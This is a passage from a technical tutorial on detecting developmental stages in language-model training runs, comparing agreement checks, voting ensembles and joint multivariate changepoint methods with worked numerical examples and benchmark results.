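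The choice of layers weakens the evidence that different models share this pattern. Nakagi and colleagues focused on layer 25 in two of the models and layer 30 in another, OLMo-0724, because all the transitions were clearest there. With 32 layers to choose from in each model, they had many chances to find the expected pattern. In OLMo-0724, the brain-encoding transition appeared in only 3 of the 32 layers. The researchers also selected brain regions for closer analysis partly because those regions showed the three-phase trend.

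The similar timing across models is better evidence, because the researchers chose layers that showed the transitions, regardless of when the transitions happened. They also got similar results with other benchmarks and with neighbouring layers, although neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other anyway. The results would be more convincing if the researchers chose the layer using some of the participants and questions and reported results for the rest.

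In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used curves only to choose which checkpoints to study. They plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement alongside the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In the language model OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion, so they included checkpoints from both ends of that plateau. They then trained a crosscoder, a tool that finds features shared between checkpoints, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the task. The main conclusions rest on those estimates rather than on the curves, though a poorly chosen checkpoint might have made the study less informative.

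### Using agreement to judge a detector

Researchers also use agreement between signals to decide whether a new one works. One example is essential dynamics, which Hoogland and colleagues used alongside the LLC in the first version of their study. At every checkpoint, they ran their two-layer language model on the same inputs and recorded all its outputs as one long list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most, to represent the training run as a path through a space of a few dimensions.

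Sharp turns in this path may mark boundaries, but random walks produce similar shapes. Hoogland and colleagues therefore accepted a turn only if it appeared at the same step and position when they viewed the path from several angles. Two turns in the language model's path passed this test.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) later computed the Hessian trace for the same kind of model. Together, the results show an odd pattern.

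| LLC boundary (step) | Turn in essential dynamics (step) | Visible in the Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | None | Yes |
| 6,500 | 7,000 | No |
| 8,500 | None | Yes |
| 17,000 | 17,700 | No, the trace keeps rising |

Each LLC boundary matches only one of the other two signals. The LLC may be detecting two kinds of change, one in the network's outputs and one in its curvature. With so few boundaries, some of the matches could also be luck. The LLC boundaries are also inexact. When Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC on other texts with slightly different settings, the stage from step 6,500 to 8,500 instead ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 for several datasets. That shift of up to 1,000 steps is larger than either gap between the LLC and essential dynamics.

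When the LLC and the Hessian trace agree, each gives some support to the other. Wang and colleagues point out that the trace uses second derivatives at a single setting of the weights, while the LLC estimate uses gradients at many nearby settings. The same mistake is therefore less likely to affect both than to affect two statistics computed from the same word counts.

Wang and colleagues also tried the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with non-zero curvature. Each such direction adds 1/2 to the LLC and the others cannot lower it, so the LLC is at least half the rank.

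Estimating the rank requires choosing how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero. Wang and colleagues first used a fixed threshold of 500, but the estimate barely changed early in training, when the eigenvalues were much smaller. They then set the threshold at 7% of the largest eigenvalue, but the resulting curve had no clear interpretation. This threshold moves with the largest eigenvalue, so the meaning of the count changes during training. With eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 10, the threshold is 7 and the rank is 3. If the largest eigenvalue doubles, the threshold becomes 14 and the rank falls to 1, although the other two have not changed.

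They doubted these estimates because the estimates missed boundaries found with the LLC, essential dynamics, the Hessian trace and measures of behaviour, and because the two thresholds gave different curves. They called the results inconclusive because the problem could be in the estimation method or in the rank itself.

It is reasonable to judge a new detector by whether it agrees with other methods, because nobody has an authoritative list of the stages in a language model's training. If several methods that work differently all find a change and the new one stays flat, the new one is most likely insensitive. The rank estimates also had a plausible weakness, because they used only 3 data samples and one random vector, while the trace estimates used 100 samples and 50 vectors.

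The list of stages and the search for matching changes in behaviour both started from the LLC, so using those stages to test other detectors risks being circular. If a detector is accepted only when it reproduces the LLC's stage boundaries, its agreement with the LLC is not evidence that the LLC is right. A detector that found a real change the LLC had missed would be judged a failure. The consensus was also weaker than it sounds, since no boundary appeared in all three of the LLC, essential dynamics and the Hessian trace.

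The difference between the two thresholds is therefore the safer reason to distrust the rank estimates, because it does not depend on the LLC. Wang and colleagues suggest a better test, measuring the rank in a model small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly but large enough to learn in stages. If the exact rank changed at transitions whose times were known independently, the estimation method would be at fault, and if it did not, the rank itself would be the wrong signal.

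## Voting on boundaries found in separate signals

In voting, researchers detect boundaries in each signal separately and keep those that appear in enough signals, rather than relying on a reader's judgement. They decide in advance how close two boundaries must be to count as the same one and how many signals are enough, so they can't adjust either choice to suit the curves. Voting works well when every signal responds to the change and the signals make independent errors, but training signals often meet neither condition.

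### The algorithm

Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, set out a voting procedure for ten detection algorithms. Adapted to training signals, it has six steps:

1. Run a changepoint detector on each signal and list the boundaries it finds.
2. Pool the boundaries from all signals and sort them by training step.
3. Group boundaries into a cluster if they lie within the tolerance of each other.
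4. Count how many different signals contributed to each cluster.
5. Keep the clusters whose count reaches the threshold.
6. For each of these, report the median step and the range of steps it covers.

Suppose the tolerance is 100 steps and the threshold is three of four signals. The loss has boundaries at steps 2,050 and 9,000, the LLC at 1,980 and 6,000, curvature at 1,900 and 1,960, and the probe score at 2,120. The five boundaries from 1,900 to 2,120 form one cluster, since neighbouring ones are at most 70 steps apart. All four signals contributed to it, so the vote keeps it. The boundaries at 6,000 and 9,000 have one vote each, so the vote discards them.

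Curvature supplied two of the cluster's boundaries but gets only one vote, because otherwise a single noisy signal could pass the threshold alone. For the same reason, the median is best taken over one date per signal. With curvature's two dates replaced by their midpoint, step 1,930, the median is step 2,015. The range of 220 steps is also worth reporting, because it shows any lag between the signals.

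Lukassen and colleagues average the dates instead of taking the median, and weight each date by the detector's confidence. They acknowledge that these confidence scores are heuristic and that each algorithm computes them differently. A detector can therefore pull the average towards its own date just because its formula gives larger numbers.

### Chaining

The third step can go wrong if it compares only neighbouring boundaries. Suppose a network goes through one transition at step 2,000 and another at step 2,300. The boundaries found in four signals fall at 1,950, 2,000, 2,060 and 2,120 for the first transition, and at 2,210, 2,280, 2,330 and 2,400 for the second. No gap between neighbours exceeds 90 steps, so a tolerance of 100 joins all eight boundaries into one cluster. The vote then yields a single unanimous transition near step 2,165, where none occurred. One warning sign of this error,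 called chaining, is that every signal contributed two boundaries to the same cluster.

Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, join neighbouring detections in this way and say when this is safe. The tolerance must be at least twice the largest dating error, because two detections of the same change can err in opposite directions. It must also be less than half the smallest gap between real changes.

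This is hard to achieve for the two-layer language model described earlier. Its LLC boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are 2,000 steps apart, so the tolerance would have to be below 1,000 steps and every dating error below 500. Estimating the LLC on different texts moved the first boundary by up to 1,000 steps, and other signals would add their own lags.

One alternative is to limit the width of the whole cluster. This prevents chaining but can split a real transition. If the same change appears in four signals at steps 1,000, 1,060, 1,120 and 1,180, a maximum width of 100 steps produces two clusters with two votes each. A rule that requires three of four votes would then miss the change, even though it appears in all four signals.

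A tolerance set as a fixed number of steps is also proportionally looser early in training than later. 500 steps is more than half of the training before the boundary at step 900, but only 3% of the training before the one at step 17,000. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the current step avoids this, and suits checkpoints evenly spaced in log time.

### How many signals must agree

Suppose that researchers divide a run into windows and track five independent signals. Each has a 70% chance of marking a boundary in a window that contains a change, and a 10% chance of a false alarm in a window that does not. The probability that at least three signals detect a change is

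10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Replacing 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.9 gives the vote a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Over 100 windows without a change, the vote would raise about one false alarm on average, compared with ten for a single signal.

A three-of-five vote usually misses a change that only one signal responds to. Suppose that this signal detects the change 95% of the time, while the other four fire at their false-alarm rate of 10%. At least two of those four must then fire by accident to reach three votes, so the vote finds the change only about 5% of the time.

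| Votes required | Detection if all five signals respond | Detection if only one responds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 96.7% | 41.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 32.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

No threshold works well in both cases. Requiring one vote keeps the change that only one signal detects, but it raises a false alarm in 41% of windows.

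The second case is realistic for neural networks because the overall loss can hide changes in particular skills. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a flat loss curve is therefore no evidence that nothing happened, but an ordinary vote counts it against the change.

A majority vote also makes detection worse when the individual signals are poor. If five independent signals each detect 35% of changes, a three-of-five vote detects only 24%.

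These comparisons are not quite fair, because the vote and the single signal have different false-alarm rates. To correct for this, suppose that each signal has normally distributed noise and that a change shifts its mean. We can then raise the thresholds for a single signal and for the average of all five until both match the vote's false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

| Method, at 0.9% false alarms | Detection if all five signals respond | Detection if only one responds |
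|---|---|---|
| One responsive signal alone | 28% | 71% |
| Three-of-five vote | 84% | 5% |
| Average of all five signals | 95% | 14% |

Voting does worse than averaging in both columns because it records only whether each signal crossed its threshold, not by how much. However, it limits the damage from a faulty signal, since a wild value that can dominate an average adds only one vote. When only one signal responds, using that signal alone is far better than either combination, if researchers know which one it is.

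### Weighted votes

Weighting the votes can help if researchers know how reliable each signal is. For independent signals, the best weight for a vote in favour is the logarithm of the ratio of the signal's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. A signal with rates of 70% and 10% adds log 7, or 1.95, when it fires and log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, when it does not. A signal that fires 10% of the time whether or not there is a change gets a weight of zero. The four unresponsive signals in the example therefore have no effect, and the vote has the same 95% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate as the fifth.

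Researchers have to estimate the weights from changes whose timing they already know. *Detecting Performance Degradation of Software-Intensive Systems in the Presence of Trends* (2016) combines changepoint detectors through logistic regression, which learns the weights from labelled examples. Few such examples exist for training runs, and the right weights may differ from one transition to the next. For example, in the linear regression transformer, the boundary at step 40,000 was obvious in the loss, but the one at step 126,000 did not show up there at all. Weights learned from the first boundary would give the loss far too much influence in detecting the second.

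### When the votes are not independent

Signals computed from the same network can easily make the same mistake. In a simple model of how this affects the 84% result, all five signals give the same answer with probability c and otherwise vote independently. The correlation between any two votes is then c.

| Correlation between votes | Detection, 3 of 5 | False alarms, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.9% |
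| 0.2 | 81% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 triples the false-alarm rate while barely affecting detection. At a correlation of 1, the five signals are no better than a single signal.

Adding near-copies of a signal has a similar effect. If three of the five signals come from the same test predictions and always agree, they form a majority, so the other two can never change the result. Repeating the training run doesn't solve this. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* averages its metrics over five random seeds. This reduces chance variation between runs, but a flaw in the analysis of the generated text would affect every seed.

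Some shared causes, such as a scheduled change in the learning rate, are real events unrelated to a new ability. Counting more signals cannot separate these events from the transitions researchers are looking for.

Signals can also miss the same change. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests methods for monitoring a network without labelled data, using training runs in which the quality of its representations started to decline at a known time. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, or choosing by RankMe, a score meant to measure representation quality, gave a checkpoint at or after the start of the decline in every such run. A third measure, LiDAR, did so in all but one. A majority vote among the three would therefore have favoured such a checkpoint every time. The median shortfall in quality was the same for each measure's choice as for the final checkpoint.

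The study also ran three standard changepoint detectors on every signal. Even the best pairings of signal and detector, chosen after the results were known, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. A majority vote among these pairings would probably have caught even fewer declines, unless the pairings mostly detected the same ones.

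Votes from separate training runs are closer to independent. If the same signal changes at a similar time in most runs with different random seeds, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this agreement is better evidence of how that kind of network usually learns than of when any particular run changed, and real differences in timing between runs can look like disagreement.

### Algorithms voting on one series

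Most evidence on voting comes from other kinds of time series, and most of it concerns several algorithms analysing the same series rather than several signals from one training run. When algorithms share a series, a change is present in the data they all analyse and has one correct date. They also share the noise, so a random blip can cause errors in all of them. Training signals have partly separate noise, but some may not respond to a change, and others may respond at a different time.

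Votes between algorithms are therefore useful evidence about voting when every voter can detect the change, but much weaker evidence when only one signal is informative. Researchers could use both kinds of vote by running several algorithms on each training signal. They should first combine the algorithms' results into one set of boundaries per signal, so that each signal still gets one vote. Otherwise, five algorithms run on the loss could outvote all the other signals.

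#### Performance tests at Mozilla

The most detailed test of voting comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers run performance tests on successive revisions of their software and look for changes that make it slower or faster. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detection methods and 15 voting schemes on 174 time series of these test results.

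Eleven Mozilla engineers labelled the changes by eye, with about five of them labelling each series. A detection counted as correct if it fell within five points of a labelled change. The voting schemes used the same tolerance to group detections from different methods. Besbes and colleagues gave every method one vote and tried each possible threshold.

They reported precision, the share of detections that were correct, and recall, the share of labelled changes that a method found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table compares Mozilla's existing method, the best single method after tuning, and a vote among the four best offline methods, which analyse a complete series at once.

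| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's existing method | 0.992 | 0.577 | 0.706 |
| Best single method (E-Divisive) | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.740 |
| Vote, 1 of 4 | 0.582 | 0.888 | 0.681 |
| Vote, 2 of 4 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.782 |
| Vote, 3 of 4 | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| Vote, 4 of 4 | 0.940 | 0.661 | 0.754 |

The vote clearly beat the best single method. Requiring two votes found more of the changes with about the same precision, while requiring three gave far fewer false alarms with about the same recall. The choice between them depends on whether avoiding missed changes or avoiding false alarms matters more.

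Voting failed for online methods, which process measurements as they arrive. The best of these, a Bayesian method called BOCPD, had an F1 score of 0.671 alone, but a vote combining it with the next three best methods scored only 0.491. Those three scored between 0.323 and 0.408 individually. A method that never reported a change would have scored 0.407, because the scoring counts the first point of every series as a correct detection. Requiring two votes cut recall from BOCPD's 0.677 to 0.386, which shows that the problem of the single informative signal also occurs in real data.

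Besbes and colleagues also tried a form of weighted vote. Mozilla's existing method is almost always right when it reports a change, so they let it raise an alert without support from the other methods. With a threshold of three votes, this raised the F1 score only from 0.768 to 0.772. It helped much more at strict thresholds, where an ordinary vote would have discarded many of the existing method's correct alerts.

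Disagreement among the labellers limits how precisely these gains can be measured. The engineers who labelled each series all agreed on only 24% of the marked changes, and 22% had the support of just one engineer. The precision score was also lenient, because it counted a detection as correct if it matched any one engineer's label. Besbes and colleagues tuned the methods and chose the voters on the same series they used for scoring. This helped both the single methods and the votes, so it is unclear how much of the vote's 0.044 lead would remain on new data.

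The tolerance became a problem when Mozilla began deploying a vote. In a survey of 12 practitioners, 7 had accepted a margin of five revisions. A senior engineer then pointed out that five revisions cover a full day of measurements, during which several separate changes can occur. The team reduced the tolerance to one revision to avoid merging them. It also made all the methods use the same window size, so the published scores do not apply to the version Mozilla is deploying.

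#### Other ensembles

Lukassen and colleagues tested their ten-algorithm vote on seven series, each with one known historical break, including airline passengers at LaGuardia around the September 11 attacks and British road casualties around the 1983 seatbelt law. The vote found six of the seven breaks and raised four false alarms. A procedure that picked one algorithm to suit each series found three breaks and raised one false alarm. The vote had twice the recall of that procedure (0.86 versus 0.43) but lower precision (0.60 versus 0.75).

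This is weak evidence for voting. Voting was compared with an automatically selected algorithm, which may have been a poor choice, not with the best single one. A detection also counted as correct if it fell within three data points of the break. One series, on Irish government debt, had only 21 points, so a detection anywhere in a third of the series would have counted.

Prabashwara and colleagues' Ensemble-SCAN instead runs one algorithm with several window sizes. The window size is the number of observations the algorithm compares on each side of a possible change. In their simulations, they used seven sizes and kept a change if at least half of them supported it. On long series, the ensemble generally beat standard methods such as binary segmentation, but those methods use different algorithms, so the comparisons don't isolate how much the vote contributed.

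The ensemble did worse on series with long memory, in which random fluctuations persist for a long time. It raised more false alarms, especially at the usual threshold of half the votes, though raising the threshold helped. A slow random drift can look like a change at several window sizes, so several votes can be wrong for the same reason. Noise in training signals may persist similarly, because each checkpoint's weights develop from the previous checkpoint's.

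Requiring a unanimous vote can give worse results than using a single detector. In *WWAggr*, Stepikin, Romanenkova and Zaytsev (2025) trained several copies of a neural changepoint detector from different starting weights and compared ways to combine their scores. They ranked the methods by F1 score, where a lower rank is better. Taking the lowest score, which works like a unanimous vote, had an average rank of 5.1, compared with 4.8 for a single detector. The median and mean did much better, at 3.0 and 3.1.

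Their own method did best, with an average rank of 1.2. It uses disagreement between detectors as evidence, pooling their scores in each of two neighbouring stretches of time and measuring how much the two distributions differ. For example, if every detector gives a score of 0.5 in the first stretch, then half give 0.2 and half give 0.8 in the second, the mean stays at 0.5. Averaging therefore detects no change, but the distance between the distributions is 0.3. The method requires scores on a comparable scale, which is easier to arrange for copies of one detector than for a loss and an LLC.

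#### Combining scores before choosing boundaries

Another option is to combine scores before any method picks its boundaries. Katser, Kozitsin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Unsupervised Offline Changepoint Detection Ensembles* with up to five cost functions, which measure how badly a proposed segmentation fits the data. They put the costs on a common scale, combined them and searched for the best boundaries. Combining scores keeps information about how strong the evidence is, which would be lost in a vote on finished boundaries.

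They tested the approach on two industrial benchmarks, the Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP) and the Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark (SKAB). A perfect detector scores 100, and one that reports nothing scores 0. The best ensemble outscored the best single cost function on TEP (41.81 to 36.88) but scored lower on SKAB (23.07 to 24.10).

Judging from the full results in *Unsupervised Offline Changepoint Detection Ensembles*, the ensembles look weaker when the method is chosen on one benchmark and used on the other.

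| Method | Best of its kind on | Score on TEP | Score on SKAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cost function (Mahalanobis, binary segmentation) | Both | 36.88 | 24.10 |
| Ensemble (minimum of rescaled costs, binary segmentation) | TEP | 41.81 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble (weighted sum of ranks, optimal search) | SKAB | 25.59 | 23.07 |

The single cost function scores higher than the ensemble whether methods are chosen on TEP and tested on SKAB or the reverse. The ensemble that did best on TEP detected almost nothing on SKAB. A version with a different search method tied with it on TEP and scored 19.77 on SKAB, still below the single cost function. For each search method, Katser and colleagues tried 16 ways to scale and combine the costs but at most five single cost functions. The ensembles therefore had more chances to score well by luck, and two benchmarks are too few to show which combination rule would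 work on a third.

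## Changepoint detection on all signals at once

Methods that analyze all the signals at once keep the strength of the evidence in each signal, which a vote discards, so weak changes in several signals can add up to strong evidence. But signals that do not respond to a change still add noise, which can hide it.

### Averaging the signals into one index

The simplest approach is to divide each signal by its noise, align the signs and run an ordinary changepoint detector on the average. Averaging four signals makes a change twice as clear if it appears equally in all of them, but half as clear if it appears in only one.

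Those figures assume independent noise. If the noise in every pair of signals has correlation ρ, the noise variance of an average of d signals is

(1 + (d − 1)ρ) / d

For four signals with correlations of 0.6, this gives a variance of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for independent noise. The table shows the ratio of the jump to the noise, with jumps in units of a single signal's noise.

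| Change | Best single signal | Index, independent noise | Index, correlations of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal jumps by 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| All four jump by 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Adding more signals of the same kind barely helps, because averaging cannot remove noise that all the signals share. Even a thousand of them would raise the 1.8 only to 1.9. Correlations of this size occur in monitoring data. Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data*, analysed pump measurements in which two variables had a correlation of 0.89 and three others had pairwise correlations above 0.6.

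### One segmentation for all the signals

Joint detection keeps the signals separate but requires them to share boundaries. Within each stage, every signal has its own mean, and the cost of a segmentation is the total squared distance of the values from those means, plus a penalty β for each boundary:

cost = Σ (value − stage mean)² + β × (number of boundaries)

The sum runs over every signal and checkpoint. In this invented example, two signals have six checkpoints each, in units of their noise:

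| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Signal B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

With no boundary, the squared error is 14.8 for A and 1.5 for B, or 16.3 in total. A boundary after checkpoint 3 lowers the total to 2.7. If the penalty is 5, this boundary is worth adding, but a second is not, because it could lower the error by at most 2.7.

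Longer runs need an efficient search. A run with 100 checkpoints has 2⁹⁹ possible segmentations, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by finding the best segmentation of the first two checkpoints, then the first three, and so on. At each step it tries every possible start for the last stage and reuses the best result for everything before that start. This finds the exact minimum, and it is fast because such a run has only 5,050 possible stages.

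PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) speeds this up by discarding stage starts that can no longer be part of the best segmentation. In the example, keeping the first six checkpoints in one stage costs 16.3. Splitting them costs 2.7 plus one penalty, and starting a new stage at checkpoint 7 adds a second penalty, for a total of 12.7. Because splitting a stage never increases its squared error, a stage that runs from checkpoint 1 past checkpoint 6 will cost at least 3.7 more than the alternative, whatever values come later, so PELT drops it from the search.

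According to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018), this can make the running time grow only in proportion to the length of the series. The extra speed matters for millions of measurements but hardly at all for a hundred checkpoints. Binary segmentation, another fast method, finds the best single boundary, splits the series there and repeats the search on each part. It never revisits an earlier split, so it can misplace changes that are close together.

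The penalty has far more influence on the result. Two means always fit at least as well as one, so a boundary lowers the squared error even in pure noise. On average it does so by 1 per signal, measured in units of the noise variance, and the search makes matters worse by picking the luckiest position. Tickle, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure*, derive a penalty for n time points and d signals of roughly

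K = b + d + √(2bd), where b = 2 log n

For 100 checkpoints this gives 14.5 for one signal, 21.8 for four and 39.3 for fourteen. Tickle and colleagues note that their bound on false alarms is conservative and recommend simulating data with no changes, then adjusting the penalty until, for example, 95% of the simulated datasets yield no boundary.

### Allowing for shared noise

The squared-error cost treats the noise in different signals as independent. If it is not, researchers can replace the ordinary squared distance with one that uses the inverse of the noise covariance matrix Σ:

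(value − mean)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (value − mean)

The values at one checkpoint form a vector with one entry per signal. The squared Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to movements of this vector that shared noise often produces than to those it rarely produces.

In the example with correlations of 0.6, a joint jump of 1.5 in all four signals has a distance of 1.8, the same as the jump-to-noise ratio in their average, because shared noise also moves all the signals together. A jump of 3 in one signal has a distance of 4.2, compared with a ratio of 3 in that signal alone. The distance is larger because the flat signals can be used to remove some of the shared noise. Subtracting about 27% of each flat signal from the responsive one lowers its noise from 1 to 0.71 and leaves the jump intact.

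This advantage depends on a good estimate of Σ, which has 10 distinct entries for four signals. Truong and colleagues describe computing it from the whole series, but that counts the changes themselves as noise. If two signals with independent noise both jump by 3 standard deviations of that noise halfway through a run, their correlation over the whole run is 0.69. The method would treat much of the joint change as shared noise and give it less weight. It is safer to estimate Σ from the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, or from what remains after a first segmentation.

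Tveten and colleagues developed a method for detecting changes that affect only some of the series in a correlated set. It did well in their simulations even when it assumed the wrong pattern of correlations.

### How flat signals hide a change

A joint fit can miss a change that is obvious in one signal. Suppose a signal jumps by one standard deviation of the noise halfway through 40 checkpoints, and consider only a boundary at that point. Splitting n checkpoints into groups of n₁ and n₂ lowers the squared error by n₁n₂/n times the squared jump, on top of the reduction expected by chance. Here the additional reduction is 20 × 20 / 40, or 10 times the noise variance.

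In pure noise, the reduction for one signal follows a chi-squared distribution with a variance of 2, so a gain of 10 is about 7 standard deviations for the responsive signal alone. Adding 13 independent flat signals leaves the expected gain at 10 but raises the variance to 28, so the same change is only 1.9 standard deviations above chance. With three flat signals, it would be 3.5. If all 14 signals jump by one standard deviation, the gain is 140, or about 26 standard deviations.

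These ratios cannot be converted directly into detection rates, because the distributions have different shapes. The next table therefore sets every method's false-alarm rate to 1% at the fixed boundary. The second case uses a much smaller jump, because most of the methods would almost always detect a one-deviation jump in all 14 signals.

| Method | One of 14 signals jumps by 1 | All 14 jump by 0.3 in the same direction |
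|---|---|---|
| One responsive signal alone | 72% | 5% |
| Average of all signals | 4% | 83% |
| Sum of all cost reductions | 24% | 35% |
| Largest single cost reduction | 42% | 10% |

The average is best when every signal moves in the expected direction, but it is nearly useless when only one moves. Summing the cost reductions is a compromise. The sum also works when signals move in opposite directions, because squaring removes the sign. In the average, the changes would cancel if seven signals rose and seven fell.

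*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* contains a real case in which one signal was much more useful than the rest. Most of the eleven standard signals kept improving while the network's representations got worse. A variant of the LiDAR measure, computed by mistake, flagged most of the declines on time with few false alarms. It relied on information about how the images were generated, so it could not be used to monitor ordinary training. In the calculation above, adding eleven flat signals to one informative signal reduces its margin over chance from 7 standard deviations to 2.

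### Methods for changes in only a few signals

Statisticians have developed several ways to limit this dilution. Most start from the CUSUM statistic, which is the difference between a signal's mean before and after a candidate boundary, scaled by the uncertainty in that difference. Taking the largest CUSUM across signals works well when one signal changes a lot, but it ignores evidence from the others. Sparsified binary segmentation, by Cho and Fryzlewicz, adds up only the CUSUMs that exceed a threshold, so most flat signals contribute nothing. Inspect, by Wang and Samworth, computes a weighted combination of the signals in which the change stands out, and gives most signals a weight of zero.

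SUBSET, Tickle and colleagues' method, also identifies which signals changed. For each candidate boundary, it chooses the set of signals that gives the largest total cost reduction after subtracting a penalty. The penalty for a set of p signals is the smaller of b + 2p log d and the K given earlier. The first suits changes in few signals, and the second suits changes in most of them.

Suppose a boundary in a run with 100 checkpoints lowers the cost by 12 for the LLC, 5 for the probe score, 2 for the loss and 1 for curvature. The total is 20, which is below K, so a fit that assumes all four signals changed would reject the boundary. Under the first option, SUBSET includes a signal only if the boundary lowers its cost by more than 2 log 4, or about 2.77. Only the LLC and the probe score qualify, and subtracting 2 log 4 from each leaves a total of 11.5. This exceeds b, which is 9.2, so SUBSET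 accepts the boundary and attributes it to those two signals.

Tickle and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 12 series, 1,000 time points and three changes, each the size of one standard deviation of the noise. An estimate had to fall within 7 time points of a change to count as correct. The table gives the average number of missed changes per dataset, with false alarms in brackets.

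| Method | All 12 series change | Only 2 of 12 change |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00 (0.01) | 1.10 (0.95) |
| Maximum | 0.19 (0.26) | 0.38 (0.41) |
| Thresholded sum | 0.01 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.25) |
| Inspect | 0.01 (0.10) | 0.19 (0.22) |
| SUBSET | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.16) |

The average missed more than a third of the changes that affected only two series. Many of the errors in the table are probably misplaced boundaries, since one misplaced boundary counts as both a miss and a false alarm. This would explain why the maximum made errors even when all 12 series changed, because it uses only one series to date each change.

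The simulations are much easier than real training data, which has fewer checkpoints and noise that is not independent. There is also less to gain with only four signals. With 100 checkpoints, the first penalty option is smaller than K no matter how many of the four signals changed, so SUBSET never uses the second.

Its list of changed signals is useful because a boundary found in the LLC and the probe score but not the loss may indicate a different kind of event from one found in all of them. But the list can be wrong if another change is nearby, so Tickle and colleagues suggest a second step that reanalyses each signal alone but allows it to change only at boundaries the joint fit found. They also show how to use a different statistical model for each signal. For example, a researcher could model a probe's correct answers as counts and the loss as a continuous measurement.

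### When the change reaches signals at different times

A joint fit assumes that all signals responding to a change do so at the same checkpoint. The earlier toy example showed that the response dates can differ widely even without noise. When they do, a joint fit usually doesn't place its boundary in the middle of them.

Suppose signal A jumps by one standard deviation of its noise after checkpoint 20 of 50, and signal B does the same after checkpoint 30. A shared boundary after checkpoint 20 fits A perfectly and leaves an error of 6.7 in B. A boundary after checkpoint 30 does the reverse. A boundary after checkpoint 25 is worse than either, because it leaves an error of 4 in each signal, or 8 in total. The fit therefore places the boundary at one of the two jumps, and if the jumps are equal, which one depends on the noise.

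The number of boundaries detected depends on the size of the jumps. The penalty for two signals and 50 checkpoints is about 15. A second boundary would improve the fit by only 6.7 here, so the method detects one change. If both jumps were two standard deviations, the improvement would be 26.7, and the method would detect two changes with a short stage between them. Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the jumps, so better measurements can turn one detected transition into two. The extra stage accurately describes the curves, but it doesn't show whether the network went through two events or one event that appeared late in one signal.

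*Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection* (Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2019) allows for delays directly. Its method, MVCAPA, looks for periods in which some series depart from their usual behaviour and then return to it. Each series may start its departure late or end it early by up to w time points, and the method selects the best-fitting delays. Stages in training do not usually end with a return to a baseline, so MVCAPA would need adapting to detect them, but its treatment of delays would carry over.

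Noise is more likely to produce a good fit when more delays are tried, so the penalty has to rise by about 2 log(w + 1) for each series included. With w = 10, the increase is 4.8. In the SUBSET example, each signal would then have to contribute 7.6 instead of 2.8. The probe score would no longer qualify, and the LLC's remaining 4.4 would not reach 9.2, so the method would miss the change unless the delays improved the fit enough.

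Fisch and colleagues measured how far the estimated dates were from the true ones in simulations with 10 series.

| True delays | No delay allowed | Up to 10 points allowed | Up to 20 points allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| Up to 10 points | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.09 |

Setting the allowed delay correctly helped a little when there were delays, but allowing delays that did not exist made the estimated dates of changes far less accurate. When delays were present, allowing too much delay was better for detecting changes than allowing too little. Allowing delays also helped on real genetic data, where the task was to find stretches of the genome with an unusual number of copies. On chromosome 16, the method found five of seven known variations when it allowed delays and four when it did not.

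Choosing w for a training run is difficult because some delays are very long. In the modular addition runs described earlier, the curvature spike preceded grokking by about 30,000 steps at a low learning rate but barely preceded it at a high one. A window wide enough for the first case could merge separate transitions in the second.

### Smooth curves and persistent noise

The basic squared-error cost assumes that a signal stays at one level, then jumps to the next and stays there, with independent noise at each checkpoint. Training curves often drift instead, and the fit then approximates the slope with a series of steps. Suppose a signal rises steadily by 10 standard deviations of the noise over 100 checkpoints. With the one-signal penalty of 14.5, the fit that minimizes the penalized cost has four boundaries, although there is no transition. Agreement between signals makes this error worse.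 If four signals all drift this way, the penalty rises to 21.8 but the evidence quadruples, and the fit has six boundaries.

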